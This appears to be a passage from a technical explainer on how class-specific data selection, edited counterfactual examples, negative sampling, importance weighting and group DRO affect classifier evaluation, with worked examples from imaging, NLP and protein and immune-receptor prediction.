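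Some filters can't be applied to both classes. Hambly and Blair filtered on RUWE, which exists only for objects in the Gaia catalogue, and their spurious marks had no match there. If they had drawn both classes from a shared pool, they would have had to drop this filter or replace it with one based on something measurable for every mark, such as its elongation on the plate.

The Henry Ford X-rays described earlier come close to this design, and the COVID-19 classifier trained on them did about as well on outside collections as on its own held-out images. Banaei and colleagues tested classes that did not come from a shared pool, comparing sets of 13 scientific papers with StackExchange posts when the model had trained on neither. In more than 99.9% of trials, their test wrongly identified the papers as training data, and testing more papers would not have corrected the error. Most of the text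 inserted into the training data came from scientific papers, and training on it made other papers more predictable too. The average log-probability per token rose by 0.042 for papers outside the training data, whereas inserting a particular paper added only 0.023.

This design requires a lot of labelling when positives are rare. If one entry in 200 is positive, finding 100 positives means labelling about 20,000 entries. A researcher can reduce the work by sampling likely positives more heavily, as long as every entry has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Weights can then correct for the uneven sampling.

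A shared filter can also discard most of the positives. Suppose a pool has 1,000 positives and 9,000 negatives, and a sharpness filter passes 10% of the positives and 60% of the negatives. That leaves 100 positives and 5,400 negatives, so the share of positives falls from 10% to 1.8%. If the classifier's recall is 80%, the standard error of that recall rises from 1.3 percentage points to 4. More seriously, the score no longer measures performance on the other 900 positives, which may be harder to detect. Because the target affects which images pass, applying the filter to both classes doesn't guarantee that its effects cancel. It is usually better to drop the filter, label some of the blurred images, and report their results separately.

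### Changing only the target

For text, researchers can create a near-copy of an example with the opposite label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid workers to turn negative film reviews into positive ones and vice versa. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. The genre and most of the wording stay the same within a pair, so a classifier can't use them to predict the label. Workers spent about five minutes on each revision and earned $0.65 for it. The whole study, which included a second task, cost $10,778.

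The table shows the accuracy of a simple linear classifier and of BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text.

| Training reviews | Linear, original test | Linear, edited test | BERT, original test | BERT, edited test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
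| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

Doubling the number of original reviews in the training set barely improved the linear classifier's accuracy on edited reviews, but adding edited reviews instead raised it by 36 points. Compared with training on 3,400 original reviews, training on a mixture of original and edited reviews also raised BERT's accuracy on reviews from Amazon (80.0% to 85.1%) and Yelp (85.3% to 89.4%).

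The edits leave traces that let BERT distinguish edited reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This did little harm in the mixed training set, because half of each class was original and half was edited. If a builder used real reviews as positives and edited ones as negatives, the same traces would help a classifier predict the label.

In benchmarks for matching captions to images, the true and false captions can differ in more than whether they match the image. Each question pairs a true caption written by a person with a false one made by altering it, such as "The grass is eating the horse." *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that models that judged only whether a caption was plausible or grammatical, without seeing the image, beat the best image models on nine of ten tasks. For a replacement benchmark, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT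 write fluent false captions and people check them. The researchers then discarded examples until a plausibility model and a grammar model could no longer identify the true caption.

Filtering only partly fixed the problem. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) gave a model trained on captions only the captions, without the pictures, and it picked the true one 82.4% of the time. CLIP, a standard image model that was also given the pictures, scored 72.9%. The grammar model used for filtering was close to chance, at 52.7%, but another text model reached 79.5%. Filtering against one model had removed only the clues to the true caption that this model could detect. One simple clue that remained was length, because many false captions were true ones with an extra object added. Udandarao and colleagues recommend drawing both captions from the same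 distribution instead of filtering afterwards.

Checking each edit can limit such traces. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) edits the suspected cue instead of the target, for example by changing the gender that a text suggests. A language model reviews every rewrite, and automatic checks reject any with fewer than 0.75 or more than 1.30 times as many words as the original. The editor can also mark an edit as infeasible. When this happens in a dataset built from pairs, the builder should drop the original too, because otherwise only the edited class has been filtered for feasibility.

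Editors also tend to make the same kinds of change. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, examined edited sentence pairs for natural language inference. Adding "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction, and negation predicted contradiction even more strongly in the edited data than in the original. On test pairs with negation but no contradiction, training on edited data lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 49.6% in one set and from 63.3% to 55.7% in another.

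A classifier also can't learn from edited pairs about real evidence that the editors leave unchanged. If they turn "two children are eating" into "two children are drinking", the classifier can learn that verbs matter, but not that the number of children can matter too. Joshi and He analyse this in a linear model where the target and a spurious cue are equally strong. Training on the pairs moves the model further from the ideal rule than training on unedited data does, unless the edited features supply at least about 77% of the target signal's squared strength. In their experiments on sentence pairs, the edited data helped on a new dataset only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples.

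Minimal pairs are therefore safer for testing than for training. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to test examples from ten datasets, usually so that the right answer changed. They estimate that one person can produce 1,000 examples in about a week. Existing models scored up to 25% lower on these contrast sets than on the original tests.

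Gardner and colleagues also count how often a model gets every example in a set right. A classifier that uses only features the edit didn't change gives both members of a pair the same answer. If their labels are opposite, it gets exactly one right, so its accuracy is 50% but it never gets a whole pair right. A high score is less informative than a low one, because the experts can't test every possible change.

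### Choosing negatives when nobody has confirmed any

Databases list many pairs of proteins known to interact but very few shown not to. Some researchers therefore make negatives by pairing proteins from different parts of the cell, which seldom meet. This makes the labels more reliable, but it lets a classifier succeed by recognising where the proteins are found. *Novel semantic similarity measure improves an integrative approach* credits this warning to Ben-Hur and Noble, who wrote *Choosing negative examples for the prediction of protein-protein interactions* (2006). *On the choice of negative examples for prediction of host-pathogen protein interactions* raises the same concern about choosing negatives that are unlike the known positives, which leaves out the hard cases.

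The alternative is to pair proteins at random and accept that a few pairs will really interact. With N proteins that have K partners each on average, the chance that a random pair interacts is K/(N − 1). *Computational prediction of the human-microbial oral interactome* used 4,707 proteins and assumed K was between 6 and 16, so between 0.13% and 0.34% of random pairs should interact. About 23 to 62 of its 18,348 negatives would therefore be mislabeled, which is a small error to accept in order to keep the classifier from learning a rule based on location.

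Pairing proteins at random to make negatives can still leave the classes different in how often each protein appears. A protein with 60 known partners appears ten times as often among the positives as one with six, but the two appear about equally often among random negatives. A classifier can then score well by learning which proteins have many known partners. Making the negatives by shuffling partners among the positive pairs removes this cue, because each protein then appears equally often in both classes.

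Immunologists face the same choice when they train a classifier to predict which T cell receptors bind which epitopes, the fragments of viruses or tumours that the receptors recognise. For negatives, they can use receptors from healthy donors or shuffle the receptor-epitope pairs in the positive data. *Machine Learning for TCR Repertoire Epitope Annotation and Pattern Discovery* explains that receptors from another dataset can differ from the positives for reasons unrelated to binding.

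*Bridging model performance and clinical utility in T cell receptor‐epitope binding prediction* (Wang, Lu and Suo, 2026) summarises a test of 50 published models. Models trained with receptors from healthy donors or patients' general repertoires as negatives could do well on their own held-out data. Their performance dropped sharply when the negatives were receptors known to bind other epitopes, and it fell towards chance for epitopes absent from training. *Modeling TCR‐Epitope Recognition Specificity* (Gfeller, Racle and Roessner, 2026) reports that many developers claimed success on new epitopes, but that recent benchmarks could not confirm it.

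Shuffling has drawbacks too. One receptor can bind several epitopes, so some shuffled negatives are really positives. *TSpred* adds that researchers must shuffle the training and test sets separately, or a receptor from a positive pair in one may reappear in a negative pair in the other. In *NetTCR-2.1*, a network trained only on shuffled negatives distinguished positives from shuffled negatives well, but did worse with negatives from a laboratory dataset. Since no single source of negatives is safe, researchers should report a separate score for each source.

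### Weighting by the chance of selection

When the dataset already exists, researchers can try to undo the selection by weighting each example by 1 divided by its chance of selection. An example from a group that had a one-in-four chance counts four times, for itself and the three similar examples left out.

Suppose the pool in which 60% of entries are clean has 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives. The builder accepts all the negatives and all the clean positives, but only a quarter of the unclean positives.

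| | Clean | Unclean |
|---|---|---|
| Positives in the pool | 600 | 400 |
| Positives selected | 600 | 100 |
| Weight | 1 | 4 |
| Weighted positives | 600 | 400 |
| Negatives, all selected with weight 1 | 600 | 400 |

Without weights, the rule "clean means positive" gets 600 of the 700 positives and 400 of the 1,000 negatives right, for a balanced accuracy of 63%. With weights, it gets 60% of the positives and 40% of the negatives right, for a balanced accuracy of 50%. Weighting the training data in the same way stops the rule from helping the classifier separate the classes.

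Weighting can't fix the original example, because the builder accepted no unclean positives. Every selected entry would have a weight of 1, so the rule would still score 70%. The researcher has to either collect some unclean positives or apply the filter to the negatives too and claim only that the classifier works on clean entries.

Very small chances of selection are almost as bad. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. When a quarter of the unclean positives get in, the 700 selected positives have an effective size of 1,000² / (600 + 100 × 16), or about 455. If only one in 100 gets in, four unclean positives carry a weight of 100 each, and the effective size falls to about 25. A single odd image among those four would then strongly influence the result.

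The weights also have to be correct. Researchers who sampled the data themselves know the chances of selection, but others must estimate them from recorded attributes, and an unrecorded attribute that affected selection will bias the estimate. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) found that weights matter less as training continues in large neural networks. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, giving some examples more weight does little to change its rule.

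### Training for the worst-off group

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) studied a related method, group DRO, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. It adjusts the weights during training. The researcher divides the training examples by class and by a known confounder, so two classes and two backgrounds give four groups. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, whereas group DRO minimises the highest group loss. It does this by giving more weight to groups that the classifier handles badly. After each step, it multiplies a group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η sets how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights to sum to one.

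Minimising the worst group's training loss failed at first for large networks. They fitted every group's training examples almost perfectly, so the worst training loss was close to zero even though the networks did badly on new examples from one group. Sagawa and colleagues had to stop training early or penalise large network weights much more than usual. The table gives accuracy on the worst group of test examples. The reweighted networks were trained with each group weighted by the inverse of its size.

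| Task (confounder) | Ordinary training | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird or land bird | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Blond or dark hair (sex) | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Natural language inference (negation words) | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Reweighting accounted for most of the gain on the two image tasks but none on the language task. A plausible reason is that reweighting corrects for a group's size, while group DRO also responds to its difficulty. But if a fifth of one group's labels are wrong, its loss will stay high, and group DRO will keep giving that group more weight even though the classifier can learn nothing useful from the errors.

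Group DRO's advantage over simpler methods may also be smaller than these figures suggest. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2022) found that reweighting the groups or cutting them to equal size was competitive with more elaborate methods. Group labels mattered more for choosing the training settings than for training. A sensible approach is to balance the groups first and try group DRO if accuracy on any group is still poor.

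Group DRO can't repair the original 60% example, because that example has no unclean positives on which to compute a loss. It also doesn't protect against a confounder that the researcher didn't use to define the groups.

### What to report about each class

Readers can judge most of these problems only if the builder reports the following for each class separately:

- the source, dates and equipment
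- every filter, how many entries it removed, and how many it would remove from the other class
- who assigned the labels and what information they could see
- any processing, editing or simulation
- the kinds of case that are rare or missing compared with the deployment pool
- for the classes together, the score of a selection-only baseline

Existing standards cover part of this list. TRIPOD+AI (2024), a 27-item checklist for medical prediction models, includes items on data sources, dates, eligibility criteria and any steps taken to blind the people who assess outcomes. It also covers whether data preparation was similar across sociodemographic groups, but not whether it was similar for people with and without the disease. That omission makes sense for a study that follows one group of patients, but when the sick and the healthy come from different collections, a paper could describe the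 eligibility criteria for the whole dataset without revealing that one class had passed an extra filter.

In the checklist from *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan ask researchers to argue that each feature is legitimate for the task and that the test set comes from the population they want to study. Researchers who answer carefully would expose a filter they know was applied to only one class, but they could miss one they hadn't noticed, because the checklist relies on argument and doesn't require a selection-only baseline.

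For immune-receptor models, Wang and colleagues suggest asking whether the test included new epitopes, whether the data came from an independent source, and whether the precision accounts for how rare true binders are. They don't suggest asking where the negatives came from, although their own results show how much that matters.
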